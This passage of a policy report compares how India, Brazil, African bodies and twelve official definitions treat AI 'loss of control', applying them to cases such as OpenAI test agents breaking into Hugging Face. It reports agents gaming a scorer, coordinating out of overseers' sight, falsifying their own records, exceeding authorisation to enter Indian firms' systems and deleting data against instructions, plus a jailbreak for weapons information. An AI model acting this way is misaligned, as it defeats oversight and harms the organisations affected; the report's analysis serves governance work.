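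The network could add some of the missing tests, but its members would then have to settle part of the disagreement over definitions. Suppose a tester in Nairobi tells an agent to stop while it is sending 40 invoices. One agent stops immediately, another finishes the invoice it is working on, and a third sends all 40 and then reports that it has stopped. Every team would fail the third agent. They might well disagree about the second, and would have to decide how quickly an agent must obey for its operator to be in control of it.

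## India, Brazil and African governments: which risks come first

Kenya is the only African country among that testing network's ten members, and neither India nor Brazil belongs. None of the three has a company that builds frontier models, so their officials deal with the most advanced AI mainly as customers. They have mostly ranked loss of control below harms they can already see, such as biased decisions and deepfakes (convincing fake images, recordings or videos).

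India's guidelines name loss of control and propose remedies for it. Brazil's Senate bill focuses on fundamental rights, while the African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, started from economic development.

### The case for putting other harms first

One reason is that foreigners own most of the technology. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in India's IT ministry, wrote in his foreword to the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) that only "a few global players" had the necessary computing power, data and models. Africa depends on those players even more than India does. It has about 2% of the world's data centres, according to the Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa*. The paper also warns of harmful data collection and exploitative working conditions.

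Depending on foreign AI models can do harm even if every model works perfectly. American export controls took two Anthropic models off the market for weeks. If a tax office in Lusaka had relied on one of them, it could have lost access, and no one in Zambia would have had a say in the decision.

Bias is another harm that officials can already see. *AI a double-edged sword for Africa*, by van der Walt, quotes the AU's strategists as writing that training data "are usually sourced from developed countries". For example, an app trained to recognise crop diseases from photographs of American maize might misdiagnose a field in Malawi.

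India's guidelines include an example that a foreign drafter would probably miss. Indian law forbids doctors to reveal the sex of a foetus, because some families abort girls. The committee wanted officials to review that law in case people get round it by using AI models to read medical scans.

Ministers also have to consider jobs and skills. The plans for AI rules that India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, described on 8 October 2026 included training and making sure that no section of society was left behind. But he called safety "the most important point" and singled out deepfakes as a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society", according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).

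Officials can also do more about these harms. A labour inspector in Pune could examine a hiring program next week, but has no right to enter a laboratory in San Francisco and examine an unreleased model. A ministry with five people working on AI can reasonably assign most of them to hiring programs.

However, some of this work, such as better language coverage, would also help people stay in control of AI agents. Kiswahili was among the languages in which AI graders did worst in the network's joint test, usually because they were too lenient. A bank in Mombasa that used an AI model to monitor its payment agent in Kiswahili might therefore miss more bad payments than a bank working in English.

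### India names the risk but does not define it

India's IT ministry released its guidelines on 5 November 2025. The drafting committee, chaired by the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran, sorted AI's risks into six categories: malicious use, bias and discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risks, loss of control, and national security threats. The committee says only that loss of control "could disrupt public order and safety", which describes a consequence but does not define the risk. The glossary defines deepfakes and algorithmic trading but not loss of control.

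The committee later wrote that there is a risk of losing control because AI systems can "evolve in ways that are difficult to fully predict". But people can control many things they cannot predict. For example, if a lender's model unexpectedly started refusing loans to farmers after an update, the lender might be able to switch it off the same day.

The committee was more specific about remedies. It wanted people to be able to review or override an AI system at critical decision points before it does harm. It recognised that people cannot do this when a system acts too fast, such as a trading program that places thousands of share orders a second. For these systems it suggested circuit breakers and other automatic limits, much as China's drafters had two months earlier. For critical sectors it also suggested regular testing, audit trails and reporting.

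The committee words its recommendation on loss of control more firmly than the recommendations around it. It says regulators should "encourage" voluntary frameworks but "require" human oversight and other safeguards, especially in critical infrastructure. But the action plan, which lists short-, medium- and long-term steps for the government, has no item on human oversight. The regulators of banks, telecoms and other sectors would have to turn the recommendation into a rule.

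Elsewhere the committee gave those regulators reasons to wait. It said they should prioritise "real and present harm" or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being, and avoid licences and compulsory approvals unless these are necessary. One of the seven guiding principles is "Innovation over Restraint". The committee also saw no need for a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". One member told DW that the Indian approach "favors self-regulation and voluntary measures", unlike the EU's.

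Shorter summaries of the guidelines also tend to omit loss of control. The committee's own ten-point overview does not mention it, and a December government release leaves it out of its list of examples, which are bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency (Press Information Bureau, 2025). An official who read only the summaries might not know that the guidelines include this risk.

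The committee warned that advanced AI systems might create "covert protocols" or work together in ways that cause "disruptive loss of control". Eight months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate their attack on Hugging Face.

### Brazil: systemic risk as harm to rights

Brazil has no general AI law yet. Pacheco (2023) proposed one in *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* to protect fundamental rights, and the Senate passed a revised version in December 2024. The revised text added duties for general-purpose AI that poses "systemic risk", a term EU law also uses.

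The Brazilian senators centred their definition of systemic risk on rights. According to DataGuidance, they defined it as potential adverse effects of general-purpose and generative AI with "a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights". The EU instead ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and its code of practice puts loss of control ahead of fundamental rights.

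For example, a model might escape from its developer and sit idle on a server in São Paulo. It would be hard to show that it had significantly affected anybody's rights. If it then deleted the records of a public hospital, it plainly would have. Another model might never leave its developer's computers but mark down thousands of school essays written in a regional dialect. The essay marker is a clearer case of systemic risk under the Brazilian definition than the idle escapee. (India's committee used the term differently again, for market concentration, geopolitical instability and changes in regulation.)

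Brazil's senators also dealt with human control, meaning people's power over automated decisions. FIEMG (2025), an industry federation in the state of Minas Gerais, praised the bill for requiring effective human supervision and for making human will prevail over automated decisions. FIEMG also described a principle of full compensation for damage from systemic risks, whether or not the use that led to the damage was intentional. A hospital that lost its records might benefit, since it would not have to show that anyone meant to delete them. But compensation comes after the damage, and a foreign developer may be hard to sue.

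Lobbying before the Senate vote was about other matters. Data Privacy Brasil's *The artificial intelligence legislation in Brazil* describes pressure from industry, unions and artists, and reports that a new version of the bill in late November 2024 moved away from stricter duties for high-risk uses. Copyright has since become the most contentious part of the debate, according to The Rio Times. The bill would make companies pay rights holders when they use protected works to train commercial AI. Technology companies warn that this could push training abroad. Artists reply that unless payment is enforceable, AI companies will profit from their work without paying for it.

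If training moves abroad, the payment rule would be somewhat less effective, but Brazil would be just as exposed to an AI agent that escaped human control. Neither side in the copyright dispute has much reason to raise this point.

The bill is now in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies. The government had to send a second bill in December 2025 because only the executive may propose new administrative bodies, according to Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act*. Deputies introduced two more AI bills in February 2026, on subjects including requirements for high-impact systems, according to Demarest's *Artificial intelligence reignites debates in the Brazilian House of Representatives* (2026). The main bill must return to the Senate if the Chamber changes it significantly, so the definition of systemic risk could still change.

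### The African Union, Kenya and Nigeria

African Union ministers endorsed the *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) in Accra in July 2024, according to the AU's web page *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). The strategy is "Africa-centric, development-oriented and inclusive", and its five areas of work are harnessing AI's benefits, building capabilities, minimising risks, stimulating investment and fostering cooperation. It thus treats risk as one part of a development plan, whereas the governments at Bletchley met specifically to discuss the risks of frontier AI.

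The African Union's AI policy documents address more than present harms. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025), at Cambridge, describes them as extending from youth innovation and climate adaptation to "existential threats". The school also asks whether a continent where nearly 600 million people have no electricity can lead a digital revolution. A finance minister could take existential threats seriously and still fund electricity first.

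Shefeni, a policy analyst who writes about African technology, argues against leaving security until later. She accepts that security may seem remote compared with economic disparity, but thinks that keeping it out of policy "will not insulate Africa" from the consequences. She also wants the continent to write its own rules so that it doesn't have to accept outsiders' rules. By her argument, African governments shouldn't borrow Europe's definition of the risk.

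Unlike Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria signed the Seoul statement, which precisely describes models that evade human oversight. Kenya then joined the testing network.

These signatures are some evidence that African governments do not object to precise language about the risk, though they do not show how either government ranks it at home. Unlike most countries, Kenya also has staff who, through its testing work, have watched AI agents fail in a national language.

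### Unreal, distant, somebody else's or an excuse

Diplomats from richer countries sometimes call all these governments sceptical about loss of control. A sceptical official might think that the risk is unreal, that it is real but distant or for others to deal with, or that powerful countries use it to keep others out.

It is hard to find an Indian, Brazilian or African official who has said the risk isn't real, and leaving it out of a press release doesn't amount to denying it. The closest official example of a denial is from Britain, where a House of Lords committee thought in 2024 that "apocalyptic concerns" were exaggerated.

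India's guidelines come closest to treating the risk as real but distant. Ravindran's committee mentioned experts who "speculate" that AI will outperform people in several fields within a decade, and asked what this would mean for governance. It then told regulators to start with present harms and left new laws for emerging risks to the long-term part of its plan. This order is defensible as long as somebody keeps checking how distant the risk is, and the committee recommended periodic reviews and simulation exercises for that purpose.

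Unnamed officials at India's IT ministry clearly held others responsible. They told reporters on 21 September 2026 that India had no need to pause its research because "we are not at the frontier end of it", according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). They said they were concerned about safety, but that "the issue is coming up with frontier models". In October, Vaishnaw assigned responsibility to companies rather than countries, saying that "the industry has to take the primary responsibility".

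The suspicion that the risk is an excuse for exclusion is easier to find in newspapers than in official documents from these countries. MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, discussed a New Delhi meeting of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China. He wanted a temporary pause, with independent evaluators inside the laboratories, because he thought the danger was real, but he insisted that the pause must not let American and Chinese companies "preserve their lead".

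Negotiators need a different answer for each attitude. Officials who think the risk is distant may respond to new evidence. Those who see it as others' problem might agree to a rule that puts the duties on developers and requires them to warn affected countries. Officials who fear exclusion will want guaranteed access to models and a seat on whatever body sets the limits, and more evidence about rogue agents will not satisfy them.

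### When the agents reached India

Indian ministers at first treated the incidents of summer 2026 mainly as a problem of misuse or consumer protection. *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Nirmala Sitharaman, the finance minister, called AI a double-edged sword and warned of cyberattacks, fraud and interference in elections. All of these threats require a person who intends harm. On 17 September Vaishnaw described regulation as "primarily about user safety". He added that nuclear technology was easier to make safe than AI because it is physical and people can more easily imagine what could go wrong.

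In a newspaper article on 20 September, *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) called for independent checks on AI systems, tiered rules on access and mandatory incident reporting. These proposals went further than the guidelines Ravindran had overseen. His committee had only wanted to encourage organisations to report incidents, and had proposed a database where they could do so without fear of penalties. Ravindran and Joshi still thought the guidelines were well made, but said India needed experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect".

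On 15 October CERT-In, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, disclosed that AI models under test had already broken into the live systems of Indian organisations and read confidential records. The agents had "exceeded the authorisation of their assigned tasks", according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026). None of the victims had noticed the break-ins, and in each case the AI company voluntarily told them. CERT-In did not name the companies or the victims.

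Eight days later, Vaishnaw said that AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). Less than a year earlier, Ravindran's committee had thought no such law was necessary. The break-ins may have influenced Vaishnaw, but he had already announced a consultation paper on 8 October, a week before CERT-In's disclosure. The subjects he listed then were mostly about users, and the paper may not cover AI escaping its developers.

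He had promised the paper within a month. On 6 December it was still delayed, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Officials may be right to rethink a draft that the incidents had made outdated, but the models will have changed again by the time they finish revising it.

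### Exposure without a frontier laboratory

The intrusions are the best evidence against the argument that loss of control concerns only countries with frontier developers. Prashant Mali, a Mumbai lawyer, had told Chatterjee the month before that India "can certainly become the victim" of such a model without building one. An organisation could be affected without being a customer of the company whose agent broke in.

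Sources in India's IT ministry said in September that the duty to report cyber incidents already covered agents that go beyond their tasks, and that the ministry was tightening the deadlines and what reports must contain. This is sensible, but an organisation cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. The foreign developer might be the only party that knows, so a useful duty would have to bind the developer, and Indian officials would have to find a way to enforce it.

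The guidelines' remedies would not have helped much either. A person at a critical decision point can override a system their organisation runs, but the Indian organisations were not running these agents and did not know they were there. The committee had mainly prepared for an Indian operator losing control of its own AI, whereas the break-ins happened because a company elsewhere lost control of its agents.

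A popular compromise has the same problem. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs an Indian technology company, proposed voluntary rules for models but binding rules for their use in areas such as hiring, credit and insurance. This would protect job applicants from a biased program, but it would not cover an agent that broke in from a foreign test without anyone in India having deployed it.

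Srinivas Padmanabhuni, who works for an AI testing company, wanted an independent regulator that could require tests and delay a release. He also stressed testing for Indian languages, accents, caste and religion. Such a regulator could keep an unsafe model out of the Indian market. But delaying a release only keeps the model in its laboratory, where these agents had started.

A stronger argument against moving loss of control up the list is that CERT-In's disclosure can also be cited for ranking misuse above it. The disclosure described criminals who used freely available AI tools to break into Indian systems for money. Attacks that had once taken days took hours, and victims who failed to clean up fully were attacked again within days. CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) reports a related point from analysts, that wider adoption of AI and its consequences are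 India's more immediate concern.

Some measures would help against both dangers. An Indian hospital that can detect an intruder in its network within an hour is safer whether the intruder is a criminal or an unsupervised AI agent. But the hospital would still depend on somebody abroad to stop the agent from trying to break into other hospitals.

### Who decides what counts

Governments without frontier laboratories therefore face a risk that they can neither inspect nor regulate. James Görgen made this complaint after a White House lunch on 29 September, where American AI executives signed a "morally binding" agreement to police themselves. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) writes that outside auditors would report to each company's board, and that no public authority would receive the reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were also planning a private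 standards body, whose tasks would include defining how companies report incidents.

A company that writes the reporting rules largely decides which incidents governments hear about. Görgen gives the example of Australia, where an OpenAI agent broke into the public health system's portal in June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, by writing to a public mailbox. Malawi would be unlikely to receive a faster or more formal warning than Australia, which is a rich ally of the United States and a member of the testing network.

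Görgen thinks the danger is real, unlike those who suspect it is an excuse. He objects that the companies that failed to contain it got the authority to manage it, and that "the rest of the world is absent" from the meetings that matter.

India's record complicates this picture, because India has twice had the chance to set the agenda. It hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, whose declaration left out loss of control, and the BRICS meeting in September. MK complained that the BRICS declaration acknowledged AI's risks but proposed no restraint on frontier development, although the Hugging Face break-in had happened two months before. Foreign pressure may have shaped both texts, but as host, India was well placed to propose a sentence about agents that break into other countries' systems and to have it taken seriously.

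Securing access to AI can also make it harder to control. At the BRICS meeting Xi Jinping proposed cooperation on open-source AI, which would suit a government that fears losing access to a foreign AI service. Once the tax office in Lusaka has downloaded a model, no supplier or foreign government can take it away. But if testers later found that the model tended to copy itself onto other computers, its developer could not withdraw it, and the office would need its own staff to know how to shut it down.

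## How the definitions differ when applied to the same events

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody was injured, and Hugging Face stopped the agents within days. The break-in was a loss of control under the UN scientific panel's definition but not under the one in the International AI Safety Report, although Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and also chaired the report. If a terrorist learned from a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, Chinese officials might call the result *shikong* (loss of control) even if the model did everything its user asked.

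### Twelve definitions side by side

The definitions differ most on whether control can be recovered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, whereas the EU's code of practice covers a case in which an engineer cannot shut down a model for an afternoon. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), written by American experts, counts losing oversight alone as loss of control, but not all the definitions do. They also cover different causes. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), for example, includes gradual changes that give AI systems more economic, cultural and governmental influence.

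In July 2025, experts from universities, AI companies and independent organisations signed a statement containing another definition at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai. According to Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, they drew it up during the World AI Conference and called on governments and researchers everywhere to keep AI under human control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the conference as China's flagship AI event, with strong political backing, but the statement does not bind any government.

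Stix and colleagues quote the signatories as being concerned about general-purpose AI systems "outside of anyone's control, posing catastrophic and existential risks". The first half of this phrase matches the International AI Safety Report, but the second half is about severity, where the Report has a condition about recovery. Suppose an agent copied itself onto a few hundred old office computers and only played chess against itself. Nobody would control it or be able to find every copy, but it is hard to see how it would pose an existential risk. The wording could mean that the signatories intended to exclude such an agent, or that they thought every uncontrolled system poses such risks.

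In the table, "any" means a definition sets no minimum severity. Britain is missing because its law does not define loss of control, and a minister gave no definition when an MP asked for one. India's guidelines mention the risk without defining it, and Brazil's Senate bill defines systemic risk instead.

| Definition | What people lose | Cause | Severity | Recovery | Can present systems qualify? |
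|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, 2025 report | Control, by everyone | A system undermines control, or people hand it over | Any | No clear path | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Control, by everyone | Mainly a system undermining control | Any | Extremely costly or impossible | Not when it appeared |
| *Singapore Consensus 2026* | Control | As in 2025, plus deliberate release and gradual social change | Any | No clear path | No, according to its drafters |
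| Shanghai statement, 2025 | Control, by everyone | Not stated | Catastrophic and existential | Not stated | Doubtful |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down | Misalignment, deception and six other listed sources | Significant impact on the EU market | May be easy | Yes |
| UN scientific panel, 2026 | Ability to reliably direct, constrain or stop | A system acting autonomously | Any | May be easy | Yes |
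| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Oversight | A model evading it | Severe | Not stated | Doubtful |
| American glossary by Brookings, 2026 entry | Ability to direct or oversee | Misalignment, deception and others | Any | Not stated | Yes |
| Chinese glossary by Tsinghua CISS, 2025 | Intended operation, or effective oversight and intervention | Any, including the spread of weapons knowledge | Any | Not stated | Yes |
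| China's Framework 2.0, 2025 | Control of AI, or of weapons knowledge | A leap in AI's intelligence, or dangerous training data | Extreme | Not stated | For weapons knowledge |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Obedience to instructions, rules or oversight | Any of several listed behaviours | Harm to humanity, perhaps only for the last item listed | Not stated | Yes, on a loose reading |
| California's reporting rule, 2025 | Control of a frontier model | Not stated | Death or bodily injury | Not stated | Yes, if somebody is hurt |

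Seven of the twelve definitions contain nothing about recovery, so a government could apply them to an escape that lasted an hour or to one that never ended.

### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues' *Loss of Control Playbook* grades events by severity. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four leading definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage.

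They rate each scenario on two measures. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, including both what the AI system might do next and what it has already set off. For example, if an agent opened the gates of a dam, engineers would have to cut off the agent and close the gates.

The mildest degree is deviation, which causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain. Stix and colleagues cite an agent that deleted a company's database after its users had told it not to change anything, and a shopping agent that bought something without asking. Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction.

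Stix and colleagues set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage. They started from a 2011 assessment in which the US Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion, then adjusted that figure for inflation. Of the 12 scenarios, eight were bounded loss of control and four ended in extinction. Because none fell below the boundary, Stix and colleagues inferred that deviation is not loss of control.

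That inference is weak, because people who write scenarios about AI rarely include harms as small as a lost afternoon's work. The two measures are also less distinct than they look, because Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both. The scenarios gave too little detail to estimate persistence separately. In principle, the scheme has a place for the agent that plays chess on old computers, which would be very persistent and almost harmless. Measured in dollars, it would probably count as a deviation, like the unwanted purchase, even if nobody could ever remove it.

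Stix and colleagues want different legal duties for each degree of loss of control, because an undefined term can lead to both false alarms and missed warnings. For example, a company might only have to log a deviation, but need a rehearsed emergency plan for a bounded loss of control. They also warn that the moment when people lose control may be hard to identify, and that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine". Someone would therefore need to review the logged deviations.

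*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) instead distinguishes mainly between cases where regaining control is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible. It notes that an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction, since people might, for instance, survive indefinitely with no say in how AI systems run the world.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest independent account of the July incident. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

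OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible, and the agents given those tasks looked for another way to get a passing score. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) reports OpenAI's own assessment that the models had inferred that Hugging Face probably held the solutions. The two accounts differ on motive, but in both, the agents did not do what OpenAI wanted. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

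The records were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". The data was missing a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI had already found and reset a message board its agents were using, but that a model still running rebuilt it within two days.

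The UN panel's definition fits these events most easily, because OpenAI tried to confine agents that were acting autonomously and could not reliably constrain them. The Chinese glossary's definition also fits because the agents were not pursuing the objective people had in mind. Tsinghua CISS adds that controlling something requires assessing it clearly and accurately and being able to correct its course. OpenAI had no such assessment during the attack. The ministers in Seoul were worried about models that evade human oversight, and these agents evaded it. METR also found that some had falsified parts of the records of their own actions, though only on a small scale. The incident was probably less severe than the risks the ministers had in mind.

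The American definition probably applies too. OpenAI did not oversee the attack, but it is less clear that it was unable to, because METR could later study about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Küsters distinguishes between finding suspicious reasoning in a single record afterwards and raising an alarm while agents are producing millions of records. OpenAI could find such reasoning afterwards but apparently could not raise an alarm during the attack. Raising an alarm is the better test of oversight because evidence found too late cannot help stop an attack.

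Read on its own, the EU wording also covers the incident, because OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents. It is less clear that the incident was severe enough. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes limited monetary harm and no physical injury, which hardly amounts to a significant impact on the EU market. However, the EU's code defines loss of control as a risk, and an incident that did fairly little harm can still be good evidence of a risk of serious harm.

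Both editions of the International AI Safety Report define loss of control in a way that excludes the incident. OpenAI could regain control by ending the test, and there is no sign that this would have been extremely costly. The Singapore Consensus excludes it for the same reason. But the 2026 edition's judgement that agents could not yet work alone for long enough to escape control is now out of date, because the agents in this incident kept several joint projects going for days.

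The other classifications are:

- Shanghai statement: probably not a loss of control. For a few days the agents may have been outside anyone's control, but it is a stretch to say that this particular attack posed an existential risk.
- China's Framework 2.0: not in its extreme scenario, since the agents wanted a passing score and were not competing with humanity for control. They did gain access to outside resources, which is one step in that scenario, and the framework does not state how many steps are enough.
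- The Hawley–Blumenthal bill: doubtful. The agents operated beyond the scope their operators intended, which is on the bill's list. If the words about harm to humanity limit every item on the list, the attack probably falls short.
- California's reporting rule: no, because nobody was hurt.

Under the Playbook's scheme, the break-in is a deviation, like the shopping agent's unwanted purchase. Hundreds of agents coordinating an attack on another company seem a much more serious warning than one agent buying something it shouldn't have. The scheme cannot easily reflect this difference because it measures the damage an event did, not what the event revealed about the agents.

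### A terrorist who gets an answer

Suppose a developer has trained its model to refuse questions about chemical weapons, but a terrorist talks the model into answering one. Framework 2.0 and the Chinese glossary both count this as a loss of control, because dangerous knowledge has spread.

Both editions of the International AI Safety Report exclude the case, as do the Singapore Consensus and the Shanghai statement, because the terrorist controls the model. The UN panel's definition also excludes it, because the model is answering a question rather than acting autonomously. Under the Seoul wording, the model itself must evade oversight, but here the terrorist got round the safeguards, which the ministers would have called misuse.

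Read literally, the EU's definition covers the terrorist's success, because a developer whose model answers a question it was supposed to refuse cannot "reliably direct" that model. The EU presumably did not intend this, since it lists chemical weapons as a separate risk. The American glossary has the same problem, because the developer could still direct the model in general but failed to do so in this case. The case is probably not a loss of control under either definition, but the wording of both leaves room to argue that it is.

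The first item on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's list is a system that behaves "contrary to its instruction or programming", which this model did. If the terrorist used the answer, the result would be harmful to humanity on any reading. The American bill and the Chinese framework would therefore classify the case in the same way, which neither set of drafters is likely to have expected. They would classify it differently if the developer had never trained the model to refuse, because the model would then have followed its programming, but the knowledge would still have spread.

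California's law treats help with such weapons as a catastrophic risk separate from loss of control. According to the California State Assembly, the law makes an exception for information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Whether a model's answer counts might therefore depend on whether similar information is already available elsewhere, such as in a university library.

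Xi Jinping may distinguish between the two cases, even though *shikong* covers both. DigiChina's *Forum* notes that his 2026 Shanghai speech separated "inherent and secondary risks", which might mean he is concerned about flaws in the design of models. The break-in would presumably be an inherent risk, and the terrorist a secondary one. But DigiChina says it is not immediately clear whether China's leaders worry about alignment the way AI safety researchers do.

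### Control as something an organisation does

Safety engineers object that most of these definitions locate the failure in the wrong place. Barrett and colleagues start from a method that engineers have used for decades in safety-critical industries. They treat a company, its staff and its machines as one system, which people must keep within certain limits. Someone gives instructions, equipment carries them out, and sensors report what happened. Control is lost when the system goes outside its limits, which can happen even if every part works as intended.

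Their method describes the Hugging Face incident well. OpenAI's staff acted on the false belief that the agents were isolated, the monitoring did not raise an alarm in time, and resetting the message board corrected the problem only temporarily. Küsters came to a similar view. He first thought the incident was a textbook case of a model optimising for its score, but after hearing OpenAI's reconstruction, he called it an organisational failure.

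A government that accepted this view would inspect companies as well as models. Its inspectors might ask the kinds of questions that labour and aviation inspectors already know how to ask, such as who receives an alarm overnight and whether that person may stop a test without waiting for a manager.

The method also counts the terrorist's case as loss of control. If one of the limits is that the model must not help anyone make chemical weapons, the developer lost control when the model answered. On this point the engineers are closer to China's position than to the EU's. But this makes the term very broad. It would also cover, for example, a bakery whose oven burns the bread.

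A more serious limitation is that Barrett and colleagues developed their framework for a simple arrangement. They acknowledge that it does not yet fully address systems with many AI agents, systems that improve themselves, or systems with no single controller. The Hugging Face incident involved hundreds of agents, so the framework explains OpenAI's mistakes better than it explains how the agents came to organise themselves. Barrett and colleagues also leave aside alignment and whether anyone should build more capable models.

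### Losing control when no AI gains it

Chin and colleagues make a more basic criticism of most definitions, which focus on whether people still control an AI system. They think people care more about being able to get what they want, such as a reliable supply of food. AI can take that ability away without gaining any control itself.

For example, a city council might ask residents for their views on a new tram line and receive 40,000 comments, most of them written by AI. The councillors could no longer tell what residents think, so they would have lost some control over their decision, even though no AI system had taken charge of the trams. None of the twelve definitions clearly covers this case, though the Singapore Consensus comes closest because it mentions gradual changes.

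Chin and colleagues name four things that people need to be in control. They must be able to set and change their goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The people and machines they rely on must also have goals that fit well enough with their own. The councillors lack a working loop because their sensing has failed.

People can also lose capacity by relying on AI that works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. The AI had not resisted anyone, but if it failed, the clinicians would be less able to do the work themselves. One study of one skill is weak evidence for a general decline, and the Report calls the wider consequences for society highly speculative.

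The criticism's most useful point is that control is relative to a person and a level. In July, Hugging Face lost control of some of its systems and OpenAI lost control of some of its agents, but both companies kept running their businesses. Of the twelve definitions, those in California's law and the International AI Safety Report are unusual in indicating whose control matters. In the law's wider definition of catastrophic risk, it is the developer's or user's control, and in the Report it is everyone's. The EU's code refers only to "humans", so it is unclear whether a hospital has lost control of a model that its developer still controls.

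### Which differences would change a government's duties

Some of the differences are only in wording. A company that can direct, modify and shut down its model can almost always direct, constrain and stop it, so an inspector would run much the same checks under the EU and UN definitions. Whether officials call the terrorist's case misuse or *shikong* also matters little to a developer that must guard against it either way. Whatever the label, the tests for weapons and for an escaping agent would differ. For weapons, testers compare what people can do with and without the model's help. For an escaping agent, they might check whether it resists shutdown or copies itself.

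The difference over oversight could affect what companies have to do. If a definition covers only the ability to direct or stop a system, a company with a working off switch may comply even if nobody is monitoring the system. OpenAI could presumably have ended its test at any time in July if it had known what the agents were doing. A rule based on the American definition could require it to have working alarms.

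Whether a definition takes recovery into account affects when a company would have to report an incident. If a duty to report depended on the 2026 wording, the company could wait until it knew that regaining control was extremely costly or impossible. By then, a warning would be much less useful to others. A rule based on the UN panel's wording could require a report on the first day, but it would also produce many reports about problems that engineers fix within hours.

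The condition about harm has already made a difference. California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which the three laws define identically, according to Arnold and Llerena. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

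When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found falsified records, which strengthens the case for deception, though the records seem to have been meant to fool the scorer rather than the staff. The condition about catastrophic risk is still hard to meet. The incident did not trigger California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

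California's law can also give a company's own definition legal force. Developers must publish a safety framework and face fines of up to $1 million for each breach of it, as METR's *Frontier AI regulations* notes. A company that promises to keep every agent inside its test environment therefore takes a bigger legal risk than one that promises only to prevent a global catastrophe.

Other duties depend on which models a law covers, and a better definition of loss of control would not change them. Küsters argues that the break-in probably falls outside the EU AI Act's reporting rules because testing before release is exempt. His argument is strong for the unreleased model involved, but weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, if that model was already on sale in the EU. Data protection law is simpler. HSF Kramer explains that under British and EU rules, a security failure that exposes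 personal data is a breach even if there was no human attacker.

Arnold and Llerena conclude that loss of control should be enough to require a report, but that a law should not limit reporting to those cases, because officials often need the report to find out whether control was lost. They would also require reports of unexpected events that reveal advanced hacking skills or failed safeguards, and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports to reduce the burden. Their proposal would cover the break-in without anyone having to settle which of the twelve definitions is right. It would also give companies less reason to argue that an embarrassing incident was not loss of control.

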